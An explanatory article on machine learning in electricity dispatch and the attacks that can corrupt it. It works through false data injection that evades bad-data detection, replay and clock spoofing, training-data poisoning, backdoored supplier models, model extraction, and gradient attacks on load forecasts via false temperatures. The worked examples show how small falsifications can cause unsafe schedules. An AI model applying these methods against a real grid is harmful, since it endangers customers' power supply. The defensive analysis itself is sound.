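# Adversarial attacks on AI tools in electricity dispatch centres, and what they imply for operator trust

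## How is a power grid dispatched, and where does machine learning come in?

Dispatch means continuously matching electricity generation to demand across a power grid. The wires store no energy, so a mismatch shifts the frequency of the alternating current within seconds, and a large mismatch can cause a blackout. A grid company does this work from a dispatch centre, a control room staffed around the clock. The person on shift, called the operator, decides minute by minute which power stations run and which lines carry the power. The Texas grid company, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), manages roughly 1,250 generating units and serves more than 27 million customers, according to its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025).

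Most dispatch calculations use circuit physics and mathematical optimisation. Machine-learning models, which take their parameters from past data, were first used for demand forecasting. *Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Technology in Power System Applications* (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2024) traces that use of neural networks back to 1990. Researchers and grid companies have since tried machine learning at nearly every other step of dispatch. Anyone who can alter a model's input data may be able to change the resulting schedule, and an adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to do so.

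### From forecast to corrective action

Planning for each day starts the day before. Forecasters use weather predictions to estimate hourly demand and wind and solar output. Those estimates inform unit commitment, the decision about which generators to switch on and when. This decision must be made early because a large steam plant needs hours to start. In much of Europe, power station owners make it largely through the market, and the grid company then checks whether the network can carry the resulting power flows. At TenneT, the Dutch grid company, that check begins the evening before.

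On the day itself SCADA, the system that collects measurements from substations and sends commands back, delivers fresh readings every few seconds. The readings are noisy and some are wrong. State estimation turns them into one consistent picture of the grid. In its simplified linear form it assumes

$$z = Hx + e$$

where $z$ is the list of measurements, $x$ the unknown state (the voltage angle at each node of the network), $H$ a matrix that follows from how the lines connect, and $e$ the measurement noise. There are more measurements than unknowns, so the grid company can pick the state $\hat{x}$ that fits them best, usually by least squares with more weight on the better meters. Bad-data detection then looks at the residual, $z - H\hat{x}$, and raises a flag when it is too large.

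Suppose two lines bring 60 and 40 MW into a junction and a third takes 100 MW out. If the third meter reads 130, the three readings cannot all be true and the residual jumps. If the first meter also reads 90, the sums balance again and the false readings pass the test, because it detects only readings that disagree with one another.

With the state known, the grid company solves for the cheapest output of the running generators, in many markets every five minutes. This is economic dispatch:

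$$\min_{p} \; \sum_i c_i \, p_i$$

subject to

$$\sum_i p_i = \sum_n d_n$$

$$P_i^{\min} \le p_i \le P_i^{\max} \quad \text{for every generator } i$$

$$-F_l \le \sum_n S_{ln} \Big( \sum_{i \in G_n} p_i - d_n \Big) \le F_l \quad \text{for every line } l$$

Here $p_i$ is the output of generator $i$ in megawatts and $c_i$ is its cost per megawatt-hour. The first constraint, the balance, requires total output to equal total demand, where $d_n$ is the demand at node $n$ (the formula ignores losses in the wires). The second keeps each generator between its minimum and maximum output. In the third, $G_n$ is the set of generators at node $n$, so the bracket is the net power that node feeds into the grid. $S_{ln}$ is the share of each megawatt fed in at node $n$ that flows through line $l$, and $F_l$ is the most that line can carry.

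With the line limits included, the problem is a simple version of optimal power flow (OPF). Full OPF also covers voltages and replaces the linear line constraint with the nonlinear equations of alternating current. Unit commitment adds start-up costs and a variable for each generator in each hour, which is 0 if the generator is off and 1 if it is on. These variables make the problem much slower to solve, because a hundred generators allow $2^{100}$ combinations in a single hour.

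The grid must also keep working after the sudden loss of any one component, a rule that engineers call N−1. In an invented example, a city needs 120 MW. Generator A, some distance away, can produce up to 100 MW at €20 per megawatt-hour, and generator B, in the city, produces at €50. Two identical circuits connect A to the city, and each can carry 80 MW. With both in service, the cheapest dispatch takes 100 MW from A and 20 MW from B, at €3,000 an hour. But if one circuit fails, the other has to carry 100 MW, which is 20 MW over its limit. A secure dispatch therefore holds A to 80 MW and takes 40 MW from B. This costs €3,600 an hour, €600 more than the cheapest dispatch, even though on most days neither circuit fails.

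Repeating this check for one dispatch of a grid with 1,000 lines takes about a million comparisons, because any one line could fail and each failure changes the flow on the other 999. ERCOT says its security-constrained OPF requires so much computation that it has to limit the scope of its real-time studies.

When a check fails or conditions differ from the forecast, the operator takes corrective action. This is usually redispatch, which means paying one generator to produce less and another to produce more. The operator can also curtail wind and solar output, or change how lines connect inside substations, which is called topology control. As a last resort, the operator disconnects customers. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (Koster, 2025) is a master's thesis that draws on observation in TenneT's control room. It describes operators searching through scattered screens for a remedy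 when conditions differ from the forecast, with narrower margins and less time than they used to have.

### Machine learning along the chain

Learned models are most clearly in operation in forecasting. ERCOT runs two forecasting tools of its own, one for the energy held in the batteries on its system and one for large flexible loads, which are big consumers that can change their demand quickly. Both update every hour and forecast two hours, a day and a week ahead. The main forecast is the average of several models, most of them built from decision trees, and a separate neural network provides another forecast for some extreme weather. ERCOT's staff consult the results on an internal analysis platform, so these two tools inform people. Forecasts in general are harder to place on a scale from advice to action, because when a scheduling program uses a demand forecast as its $d_n$, an error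 in the forecast can reach the schedule without anyone deciding to accept it.

Bad inputs can reach the dispatch calculation without any attacker. ERCOT found that most of its market price anomalies came from erroneous data fed into its real-time economic dispatch. Its rule-based checks are slow, and some problems could stay hidden for more than six months. ERCOT is developing a tool that combines statistical tests with machine learning to find these errors sooner. The paper lists the tool under current uses but describes it as still in development in August 2025.

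OPF proxies are meant to speed up the slow optimisation problems. An engineer solves many thousands of OPF problems offline and trains a neural network to predict the solution from the pattern of demand. The trained network then produces an approximate dispatch in a fraction of the time a conventional solver takes. Unlike the solver, it does not enforce the constraints, so its dispatch may violate them even though every example it learned from obeyed them. A grid company could use a proxy to screen scenarios or to give a conventional solver a first guess, and in both cases a conventional calculation still comes between the network's output and the generators. ERCOT lists faster security-constrained OPF only as a potential use. Whether learned models can speed up unit commitment and stay accurate is still a research question. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI, 2026), an American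 research body for the electricity industry, ran a competition to investigate it using data from the Irish power system.

Stability assessment predicts what would happen in the seconds after a fault, in particular whether the generators would stay in step with one another. Simulating this takes time, so researchers train classifiers on batches of simulated faults and use them to label the present state as stable or unstable. Chen and colleagues devote more pages of their literature review to this application than to any other. The output is a warning to the operator, and it would trigger an action only if a grid company connected it to an automatic protection scheme.

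The best-documented tool in a working control room is for topology control. A substation often has two busbars, the heavy conductors to which its lines attach, joined by a switch called a coupler. Opening the coupler splits the lines into two groups and changes how power flows through the surrounding network. This costs almost nothing compared with redispatch, but the number of possible combinations makes it difficult to choose one. Nine substations with ten configurations each would have a billion combinations.

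*GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes how TenneT handles this for a congested part of its 110 kV grid with nine controllable substations. GridOptions runs in the evening on the next day's forecasts and may take about an hour. It first discards layouts that break simple rules, such as having more than three couplers open or leaving part of the grid cut off after a single failure. It then computes approximate power flows for the remaining layouts at every time step, with all lines in service and with each single outage. Of the layouts that stay within limits, it keeps those that stay safe longest, so that operators would not have to switch every hour. It then treats the day as a route-finding problem. Each layout at each time step is a point, the distance between points at successive time steps reflects switching and line loading, and the best plan is the shortest path.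 Repeating the search with different weights on these factors gives plans with different trade-offs, and a selection step reduces these to 20 or 30. The simulator that TenneT uses in normal operations recalculates the full alternating-current flows for each plan. The operator sees the plans side by side and chooses one.

None of these steps contains a trained model. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) nonetheless calls GridOptions the first AI-based decision-support tool in the control room of a transmission grid, which is fair if AI includes search and optimisation. GridOptions has no learned parameters for an attacker to exploit, though a false forecast or a wrong grid model would still lead it to poor plans. *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning*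 (Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues, 2026), published by TenneT staff, also describes planning methods without a trained model, namely exhaustive enumeration and an evolutionary search.

*Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025) reports that GridOptions showed even simple switching plans can cut congestion by 10 to 20 per cent. However, GridOptions covered only a small part of the Dutch grid (eight substations, by the paper's count) and ran too slowly for anything but day-ahead use. NESO, the system operator for Great Britain, found topology-optimisation tools partly developed and operational at 13 grid companies in Europe, Asia and the United States, with savings of up to 100 million dollars. It still considers the technology to be at an early stage. In most cases, a support team runs the simulations by hand and then advises the operators.

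In reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) learns by trial and error, here by switching lines in a simulated grid and collecting a reward when overloads disappear. The method is attractive because a trained agent works quickly. *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022) adapts a method known from board games to build an agent that produces recommendations in under a second. Such an agent can act alone, step after step, in the simulator, but in the control-room assistant that the paper proposes, it offers several switching actions with a forecast of their effects and an N−1 check, and the operator decides. *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) extends the idea to planning the day before. Its public prototype runs in the simulation environment Grid2Op, and the evidence for learned topology control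 still comes from simulation.

Language-model assistants are the newest of these tools and have advanced the fastest. EPRI's aLLarMa, a public demonstration, answers plain-English questions about alarms and network data, and in 2026 EPRI added basic suggested actions. EPRI says the design has guardrails that "eliminate hallucinations", but its presentation offers no test results to support this strong claim. Choi's *Control Room of the Future* presents a comparable alarm tool that runs on the grid company's own premises and has funding from the US Department of Energy.

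The California grid company, California ISO, has gone further, according to its supplier. Khuhro reports in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* that several cooperating language-model agents are in production there to review planned outages. California ISO coordinates reliability for much of the western United States and receives more than 700 new outage requests a day, which take analysts about 40 hours to review. Each night, the agents review the 500 or more requests for the next day in under eight minutes and flag anomalies, and human reviewers make the final decisions. Khuhro is an executive at OATI, which built the system with California ISO, and he gives processing times but not what share of problems the agents miss.

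It is hard to tell how common these uses are across the industry. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's grids, surveyed the industry for a white paper published in November 2024. EPRI began a wider exercise a year later. *AI for Transmission Operations and Planning* (Tuohy, 2025) describes a list of 260 use cases, for which utilities were to grade the priority and describe any demonstrations. This design is better suited to measuring interest than routine use. Individual grid companies sound cautious. PJM (2024), which runs the grid in all or part of thirteen US states, concluded from its own experiments that the potential is enormous but will take time to realise. ERCOT attributes its slow adoption partly to its engineers being unable to follow how some models reach their results.

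### The vocabulary of attack

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a model's input, chosen to make the output wrong. If $f$ is the model and $x$ its true input, the attacker looks for a change $\delta$ that moves $f(x + \delta)$ as far as possible from the right answer while keeping every component of $\delta$ below some bound $\varepsilon$. For example, an attacker might shift a dozen voltage readings by half a per cent each so that a stability classifier labels an unstable grid state "stable".

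Whether a perturbation counts as small depends on the setting. For images, where much of the research began, a small change is one that people do not notice. In a dispatch centre, it is one that stays within normal measurement noise, or that passes bad-data detection and any plausibility checks the grid company applies. These checks may catch a numerically tiny perturbation but miss a fairly large one if none of them covers that input. The results of studies of attacks on dispatch tools therefore depend heavily on the choice of $\varepsilon$.

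Attacks also differ in when they happen. Evasion alters the inputs of a trained model. For example, if someone changes tonight's wind-speed feed, a sound forecasting model predicts too much wind power for tomorrow. Poisoning alters the data a model learns from. If someone lowers the recorded demand for past public holidays and the grid company retrains its model on those records, the new model underestimates demand on the next holiday even though that day's inputs are correct. Correcting the feed ends an evasion attack, but a poisoned model stays wrong until someone finds the bad records and retrains it.

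Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's internal parameters, for instance from a stolen copy of the model file, and can calculate which inputs to change and in which direction. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't have the parameters, but might find a forecasting service's weak points by sending it many inputs and recording the outputs, or train a substitute model on public data, hoping that what fools the substitute also fools the original. White-box studies show how bad the damage could get, but an outsider's abilities are closer to those assumed in black-box studies. Many published experiments fall in between, with an attacker who knows the type of model and the grid layout but not the exact parameters.

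### Average accuracy and the worst case

Developers usually report a forecasting model's accuracy as its average error over past days that they held back from training. That average is a sensible measure for ordinary use, but it is little help in judging how the model would perform under attack.

Suppose a model predicts a region's demand as a weighted sum of 100 substation readings, where every weight is either +0.5 or −0.5 and each reading is off by 1 MW. If the errors are random, they mostly cancel, and the typical error in the forecast is $0.5 \times \sqrt{100} = 5$ MW. An attacker who knows the weights can raise each reading with a positive weight and lower each one with a negative weight, so that the errors add up to $0.5 \times 100 = 50$ MW. The forecast error is then ten times as large, although no single reading is further off than before. This ratio grows with the square root of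 the number of inputs, so it would be 100 for a model that reads 10,000 values. A neural network behaves roughly like a weighted sum for small changes around a given input, so the same reasoning applies. The held-back days contain random errors, but no errors chosen to add up in this way unless someone put them there.

Averages also hide rare failures. A model that is off by 1 per cent in 8,750 hours of the year and by 30 per cent in the other ten has an average error of 1.03 per cent. One of those ten hours would rarely coincide with a strained grid by chance. But an attacker who knows what distinguishes those hours can wait for one to occur when the grid is strained, or recreate the conditions in the model's input data.

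Forecast errors of the same size also count equally in the model's average error, even though one can do more harm than another. In the earlier example, generator A can securely send 80 MW to the city, and we assume here that generator B needs four hours to start. If the forecast is 40 MW and demand turns out to be 47 MW, A produces the extra 7 MW without trouble. If the forecast is 78 MW, the grid company leaves B switched off. When demand then reaches 85 MW, the operator can either send all of it over the two circuits and accept that a fault on one would overload the other, or disconnect 5 MW of customers until B is running.

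## Where can an attacker reach the data and models?

To cause an error like that one, an attacker has to change data or a model somewhere between the field meters and the operator's screen. Each point along that path requires different access and has different checks. For example, bad-data detection covers the grid's own measurements but not weather forecasts or training data.

### Field measurements

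Meters in substations record voltages, the power flowing along lines and the power entering or leaving the grid at each node. To falsify a reading at its origin, an attacker has to tamper with the meter or with a computer that stores its readings, and many of these are in physically protected places. The false reading must then get past bad-data detection. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009) introduced an attack that does this, false data injection, in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*. Bad-data detection had seemed able to catch deliberate falsification because engineers had already extended it to cope with several faulty meters whose errors are related. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) give the full mathematics in a longer paper with the same title.

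The measurement model is again $z = Hx + e$, now with $m$ meters and $n$ unknowns. Weighted least squares gives the estimate

$$\hat{x} = Kz, \qquad K = (H^T W H)^{-1} H^T W$$

where the diagonal matrix $W$ holds the meters' weights. The test raises a flag if $\|z - H\hat{x}\| > \tau$. The bars stand for length, the square root of the sum of squares, and the grid company sets the threshold $\tau$ so that ordinary noise rarely causes a false alarm.

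Suppose an attacker adds the vector $a = Hc$ to the readings, where $c$ is any list of $n$ numbers. Multiplying out shows that $KH$ is the identity matrix, so the new estimate is

$$\hat{x}_a = K(z + Hc) = \hat{x} + c$$

and the new residual is

$$(z + Hc) - H(\hat{x} + c) = z - H\hat{x}$$

Adding $Hc$ to the readings leaves the residual unchanged, because $Hc$ is the change the meters would have shown if the state had really moved by $c$. The false readings therefore pass the test whenever the true ones do, however strict the threshold.

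The earlier example of a junction with three meters shows this in numbers. The unknowns are the two incoming flows, and the third meter measures their sum, so

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

With some noise, the meters read 61, 41 and 99 MW. With equal weights, least squares gives estimates of 60 and 40 MW. The residual is (1, 1, −1), and its length of 1.7 is below the threshold of 4, so the readings pass. If an attacker adds 30 MW to the third reading alone, the length rises to 15.6 and the test flags the readings. But if the attacker chooses $c = (30, 0)$, then $a = Hc = (30, 0, 30)$. The readings become 91, 41 and 129 MW, the estimates become 90 and 40 MW, and the residual is still (1, 1, −1).

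The attacker in this example needs to control any two of the three meters. Liu, Ning and Reiter prove that a suitable false vector always exists for an attacker who controls more than $m - n$ meters. In their largest test grid, which has 300 nodes and 1,122 meters, that guarantee requires more than 800 meters. An attacker who can choose which meters to control needs far fewer. In most cases, 10 were enough to shift one chosen voltage angle by a chosen amount. This is because each reading depends on only a few nearby angles, so an attacker who fakes a change at one node has to falsify only the meters around it.

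Small errors that don't fit this pattern can also pass the check if they keep the residual below the threshold. In the example, an attacker with access to only the third meter could raise its reading by 9 MW, to 108 MW. The residual would have a length of 3.5, still below the threshold of 4, and both estimates would be 3 MW too high. Liu, Ning and Reiter call this a generalised attack. A looser threshold lets an attacker introduce larger errors this way, even when no meter is faulty.

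The attack requires a lot of knowledge about the network, because $H$ depends on how the lines connect and on their electrical properties. $H$ also changes whenever maintenance or a fault takes equipment out of service, and normally only the control centre has the current version. An attacker using last week's $H$ may inject a vector that no longer fits, which raises the residual. Liu, Ning and Reiter add that experienced operators may notice something odd in the results even when the attack passes the test.

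Their proof uses the linear model, called the DC model, which is an approximation. They warn that false vectors calculated from it may have limited effect on large grids, where the approximation is less accurate. Zografopoulos, Largman and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems*, written for a task force of the IEEE Power and Energy Society, give the equivalent for the full alternating-current (AC) model. There the measurements are $z = h(x) + e$, where $h$ is a nonlinear function, and the false vector is

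$$a = h(\hat{x} + \Delta) - h(\hat{x})$$

With this vector, the state $\hat{x} + \Delta$ fits the false readings exactly as well as $\hat{x}$ fitted the true ones. If the calculation converges to the best fit, the estimator will return either this state or another that fits at least as well.

The AC attack requires more information because the false vector depends on $\hat{x}$, the state of the grid at that moment. If a meter reads the square of the unknown, for example, moving the estimate from 10 to 11 requires adding 21 to the reading, but moving it from 20 to 21 requires adding 41. In a linear model, the same shift always requires the same addition. An AC attacker therefore needs the network model and a recent estimate of the state, at least around the target.

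### False data in a conventional dispatch program

None of this involves machine learning, and neither does the damage that can follow. An ordinary optimisation program that works correctly can still produce the wrong dispatch if someone changes the limits it uses. In the earlier example of the city, each circuit can carry 80 MW and the secure dispatch costs €3,600 an hour. If someone lowers the recorded limit of the circuits to 60 MW, the program takes only 60 MW from the cheap generator A and the other 60 MW from B, which raises the cost to €4,200 an hour. If someone raises the recorded limit to 100 MW, the program takes 100 MW from A, and the loss of one circuit would then overload the other by 20 MW.

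Umar and Felemban (2021), in *Rule-Based Detection of False Data Injections Attacks against Optimal Power Flow*, tested how false demand readings affect a conventional optimal power flow (OPF) calculation. They assumed that an attacker could falsify the demand at several nodes but not the generators' own measurements, and used search algorithms to find the most expensive combination of false readings. In simulations on simplified grids, the worst attacks they found raised generation costs by 15.6 per cent with 6 nodes and 74 per cent with 118. An earlier analysis that they cite found an increase of at most 2 per cent on a 5-node grid, for an attack designed to pass bad-data detection. The difference suggests that the increase in generation costs depends heavily on how freely the attacker can change the data.

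### Communication links

Readings reach the dispatch centre through gateways and programs that translate between protocols. An attacker who controls one of these points can alter the values in a message while keeping its format valid. They can also record a full set of readings and send it again later. The replayed set passes the residual test because the readings were consistent when the meters took them, so the attacker does not need to know $H$. If readings from 3 a.m. are sent again at 6 p.m., the state estimate shows a night-time grid during the evening peak. Authenticated time stamps can block replay attacks.

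An attacker can also target the clocks. Phasor measurement units, which compare voltage angles across the grid, take their time from satellites. On a 50 Hz grid a full cycle lasts 20 milliseconds, so a false satellite signal that shifts the clock by one millisecond shifts the measured angle by 18 degrees. Zografopoulos and colleagues report that researchers have reproduced such errors on test rigs that connect real hardware to a simulated grid. An attacker can also block or delay messages, which leaves dispatch tools working with old values.

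Researchers disagree somewhat about how well these links are protected. In *False Data Injection Attacks on Data-Driven Algorithms in Smart Grids*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) consider them hard to tamper with, because critical data usually travel encrypted over optical fibre and control commands require authentication. Zografopoulos and colleagues point out that many devices in the field still lack the security extensions defined in the communication standards. Authentication also confirms only who sent a reading, so a message from a genuine but compromised meter is still accepted.

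### Weather services and other outside feeds

A demand forecast needs temperatures, which often come from an outside weather service. Forecasting tools may also use market data, smart-meter readings and cloud services. An attacker can falsify such an input without access to the dispatch centre, but needs control of the provider's server, the grid company's account with the provider or the connection between the two companies.

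Bad-data detection cannot catch a false temperature reading, because no row of $H$ links a temperature to a power flow. The remaining checks are plausibility limits and comparison with other sources. A limit of −20 to 40 °C would block a reading of 400 °C but not one of 24 °C when the true value is 20 °C, and errors of a few degrees can change a simulated generation schedule. Comparison with a second weather provider would reveal the difference, unless both providers take their data from the same source.

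### Customer-side devices

Solar panels and batteries in homes and businesses connect to the grid through converters, whose controllers respond to their own voltage and current readings. Liu, Liu and colleagues note that these readings often travel as analogue signals or without encryption. They propose an attack that falsifies the readings inside some converters, causing them to disturb the local voltage slightly. The aim is to make a data-driven model, such as a stability classifier, produce a wrong result. Because the voltage disturbance is real, the grid company's meters record it correctly, and encrypting the data after that point does not prevent the attack.

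The paper assumes an attacker with considerable access, who can observe the model's inputs and outputs and has already compromised some of the units. The attacker knows how those units' controllers work but does not know the model's parameters. The paper also leaves out the effect of weather on the units' output, although this effect would make the disturbance harder to plan.

Someone who controls many large appliances, such as car chargers and heat pumps, can change demand itself. Checks for false data can't detect this attack because every reading is true. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Vulnerability of Machine Learning Approaches Applied in IoT-based Smart Grid*, cite an estimate that the European grid could lose synchronism if malware altered the power consumption of more than 2.5 million devices. Far fewer devices might be enough to produce demand patterns that are absent from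 a forecasting model's training data. Operators would also struggle to identify the cause from the pattern alone. Zografopoulos and colleagues describe an unplanned event in 2024 in which about 1.5 GW of data-centre load disappeared almost instantly, and say that such events resemble these attacks.

### Training archives

Grid companies store years of measurements, forecasts and outcomes, and train their models on them. To poison a model, an attacker has to gain write access to this archive, falsify the data as the grid company collects them, or change the labels that tell a classifier which past states were stable. Zhang and colleagues write the attacker's task as two nested optimisation problems:

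$$\max_{D_p} \; L(D_t, \theta^*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^* \in \arg\min_{\theta} \; h_\theta(D_{tr} \cup D_p)$$

Here $D_{tr}$ is the genuine training data, $D_p$ the false records and $D_t$ the cases in which the attacker wants the model to fail. In the inner problem, the grid company trains the model as usual, choosing the parameters $\theta^*$ that minimise the training error $h_\theta$. In the outer problem, the attacker chooses the false records that maximise the trained model's error $L$. The attacker therefore has to predict how retraining will change the model.

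How much a falsified record changes a forecast depends partly on the training method. Suppose a grid company forecasts holiday demand as the average of the last ten holidays, all of which came to 1,000 MW. If an attacker changes one record to 500 MW, the forecast falls to 950 MW, whereas a forecast based on the median would stay at 1,000 MW. Neural networks usually minimise an average error over all their training examples, so a few extreme records can influence them too, though the effect is harder to calculate.

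Access controls and comparison with a protected copy can reveal changes made after the data were stored, but not readings that were false on arrival. A set of false readings that passes the residual test goes into the archive as normal measurements and may later become training data.

### Suppliers' models and updates

A grid company that buys a forecasting model also depends on software that neither it nor the supplier wrote. *7 AI Threats Utilities and Co-ops Are Not Ready For*, a trade-press article in T&D World, lists machine-learning frameworks, libraries for graphics processors and dozens of smaller packages behind a single AI service. An attacker who can alter one of these components, or an update to it, may reach the servers that process grid measurements. A model downloaded from a public repository may also contain a backdoor that makes it fail only when its input shows a particular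 pattern.

Testing on past data is unlikely to find a backdoor, because the pattern that triggers it may not occur on any of the test days. In North America, the reliability standard CIP-013-2 requires companies to assess the security risks of their suppliers. Such an assessment can show how carefully a supplier controls its updates, but does not examine what a model's parameters do. According to T&D World, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, the US energy regulator, told companies in its audits to evaluate their dependence on cloud services and third-party AI. Another possible check is a software bill of materials, a list of all the components in a product. Zografopoulos and colleagues cite an empirical study in which such lists proved less useful for managing vulnerabilities than their advocates had promised.

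### The operator's display

Even if the data and the model are sound, an attacker who controls the computer behind a display can change what the operator reads. NERC's *2025 Emerging Security Risks Survey Supplemental Information* (2025) describes a hypothetical case in which ransomware spreads from the office network to the control network because the firewall rules are too permissive. The ransomware encrypts several control devices and displays a ransom note on the operators' screens.

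An attacker who can alter the operator's display could make subtle changes, such as showing a line at 70 per cent of its limit when the state estimate gives 95, or swapping the labels on two recommended switching plans. The operator could discover this only by comparing the display with a source the attacker does not control, such as a separate monitoring system or a telephone call to the power station.

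### What machine learning adds

The US Department of Energy's *Cybersecurity Awareness* (2021), a set of slides, separates conventional cyberattacks, which exploit human mistakes in code, from adversarial attacks on AI, which exploit the limits of algorithms and their reliance on data. False data injection fits neither category, because it relies entirely on data and needs no mistake in the state-estimation code, but its target is a least-squares calculation with no machine learning in it. Reliance on data is an old weakness of dispatch that machine learning makes worse in more specific ways.

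One of these is sensitivity to small changes. If false readings raise the stated demand by 1 MW, a conventional economic dispatch program schedules exactly 1 MW too much, although the choice of generators may change abruptly. An OPF proxy does not enforce the balance between generation and stated demand unless its designers build it in. Many small changes to its inputs may therefore add up to a much larger error, as in the earlier example of the 100 substation readings.

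Physics limits how far an attacker can exploit this. Much of the early research borrowed methods from image recognition, such as the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every input by the same small amount in whichever direction increases the model's error. Zografopoulos and colleagues present a comparison in which this method quickly fooled an image classifier but had little success against a neural network trained to detect false data injection. As the perturbation grew, the residual passed the bad-data threshold before the attack became effective. The junction example shows why. Adding 5 MW to all three readings raises the residual's length from 1.7 to 4.6, above the threshold, while adding 5, 5 and 10 MW leaves it unchanged.

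Researchers have since designed attacks that satisfy both conditions. These attacks start with a false vector that already passes the residual test and adjust it until it also evades the neural network. Adjustments that succeed more often generally weaken the effect of the original false vector. The residual test also protects only models whose inputs pass through state estimation, so it does not protect a forecasting model that reads temperatures.

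An attacker can target an AI tool's training data, whereas a conventional solver has none. Engineers may use historical records to help choose the solver's settings, but the solver does not derive its rules from them.

An attacker may also be able to copy a learned model by querying it, which researchers call model extraction. If a forecast is a constant plus a weighted sum of 100 readings, 101 well-chosen queries reveal every weight exactly. A neural network takes many more queries, and the copy is usually approximate. The attacker can then search the copy for harmful inputs without sending anything suspicious to the grid company. Limits on the number of queries, and on who may send them, make copying harder but don't stop someone who records the model's normal traffic. Liu, Liu and colleagues regard intercepting data as much easier than altering it.

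### Official threat lists

In 2024 the US Department of Energy sorted the risks of AI in critical energy infrastructure into four categories: unintentional failures of AI, adversarial attacks against AI, hostile uses of AI, and compromise of the AI software supply chain. Sending false temperatures to a forecasting model would count as an adversarial attack, and a backdoor in a supplier's model would count as a supply chain compromise. Hostile uses are those in which the attacker uses AI as a tool, for instance to write malware.

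NERC organises its 2025 survey around general security weaknesses. It asks about ransomware and about sites that its standards class as low-impact, where the mandatory controls may be too weak. In its scenario for these sites, attackers get in because the equipment doesn't require a second proof of identity at login. Neither entry is specific to machine learning, but both describe ways to reach the measurements and computers that a dispatch tool depends on.

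Zografopoulos and colleagues sort threats by the layer where the attacker acts: devices, communication, control, or markets and data. They emphasise that an attack on one layer can spread to the others. A separate table lists the possible consequences for each use of machine learning: wrong generation schedules and reserve plans for forecasting, unsafe actions for autonomous control, and wrong recommendations to operators for language-model assistants. Their list of layers is the most useful of the three for tracing an attack through a dispatch centre. It does not separate attacks from ordinary failures, so the Department of Energy's categories are better for that purpose.

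A list of possible attacks isn't enough to decide which deserve the most attention. US agencies had to submit AI risk assessments for the critical infrastructure sectors they oversee, including energy, by January 2024. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Artificial Intelligence* that none of them fully covered the six basic steps of a risk assessment. The government issued a revised template that August, but GAO found that it still didn't fully address how likely each risk was.

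## How can a few degrees of false temperature change the generation schedule?

The forecasting model turns a false temperature into a wrong demand forecast, and the unit commitment program then chooses the next day's generators to match that forecast. Either step can magnify the error. A neural network may respond to a small change in temperature much more strongly than real customers would. Unit commitment can only switch whole generators on or off, so a forecast error of a few megawatts can remove several hundred megawatts of capacity from the schedule.

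### The attack as an optimisation problem

The attacker tries to move the forecast as far as possible in one direction without changing any temperature enough for someone to notice. Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, set this out as an optimisation problem. In slightly simplified notation, it is

$$\min_{\tilde{T}} \; \gamma f(\tilde{T}, r) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\tilde{T}_i - T_i| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } i$$

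Here $f$ is the trained model, $T$ is the list of correct temperature inputs for different hours and places, and $\tilde{T}$ is the false list. The attacker leaves the other inputs $r$, such as past demand and the day of the week, unchanged. Setting $\gamma = 1$ lowers the forecast, and setting $\gamma = -1$ raises it. Unlike training, which adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the error, the attack adjusts the inputs to increase it.

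Suppose a model forecasts 975 MW for a winter evening. Its forecast falls by 4 MW for each degree Celsius added to tomorrow's temperature and rises by 1 MW for each degree added to today's. If the limit $\varepsilon$ is 1 °C, the attacker raises tomorrow's temperature by one degree and lowers today's by one, and the forecast drops to 970 MW.

In a neural network these slopes, which together form the gradient, change from one input to the next. The attacker therefore takes a small step, recalculates the slopes and repeats:

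$$\tilde{T}^{(j+1)} = \tilde{T}^{(j)} - \alpha \gamma \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla f(\tilde{T}^{(j)})\big)$$

The step size is $\alpha$, and the attacker trims any change that exceeds the limit. This search can miss the most harmful input, so the errors researchers find with it are a lower bound on the worst error possible within the limit.

In a white-box attack, the attacker calculates the slopes from the model's parameters. An attacker without those parameters can work out false temperatures on a substitute model trained on historical demand and weather. This works only if the two models respond alike. They often do, though Chen, Tan and Zhang call the reason an open theoretical question. *Is Machine Learning in Power Systems Vulnerable?* (Chen, Tan and Deka, 2018) describes an earlier test that used a substitute to attack a model forecasting the energy use of one simulated office building.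 Average changes of about 1 per cent in temperature and 7 per cent in occupancy raised the model's error from 5.3 to 31.6 per cent. The test shows that attacks can transfer between models, but it is weak evidence about attacks through weather feeds because the altered inputs came from the building's own systems.

The other black-box method estimates the slopes from queries. The attacker requests two forecasts that differ in a single temperature and divides the difference in output by the difference in input:

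$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial T_k} \approx \frac{f(T + \delta e_k) - f(T - \delta e_k)}{2\delta}$$

where $e_k$ is a list of zeros with a 1 in position $k$. In the example above, raising and lowering tomorrow's temperature by 0.1 °C gives forecasts of 974.6 and 975.4 MW, so the slope is −4 MW per degree. A model that takes 24 hourly temperatures for each of five cities needs 240 queries for every step of the search.

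### How 5 MW can remove a 500 MW unit

Suppose a grid company has three generating units of 500 MW each and must switch on enough to cover forecast demand plus a 3 per cent reserve. A forecast of 975 MW requires 1,004 MW of capacity, so the company needs three units. A forecast of 970 MW requires 999 MW, so two are enough. The one-degree attack above therefore removes one unit from the next day's schedule.

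Real demand then turns out to be 1,020 MW. Three units could have supplied up to 1,500 MW, but two can supply only 1,000 MW. Some customers lose power unless the operator finds 20 MW elsewhere in time.

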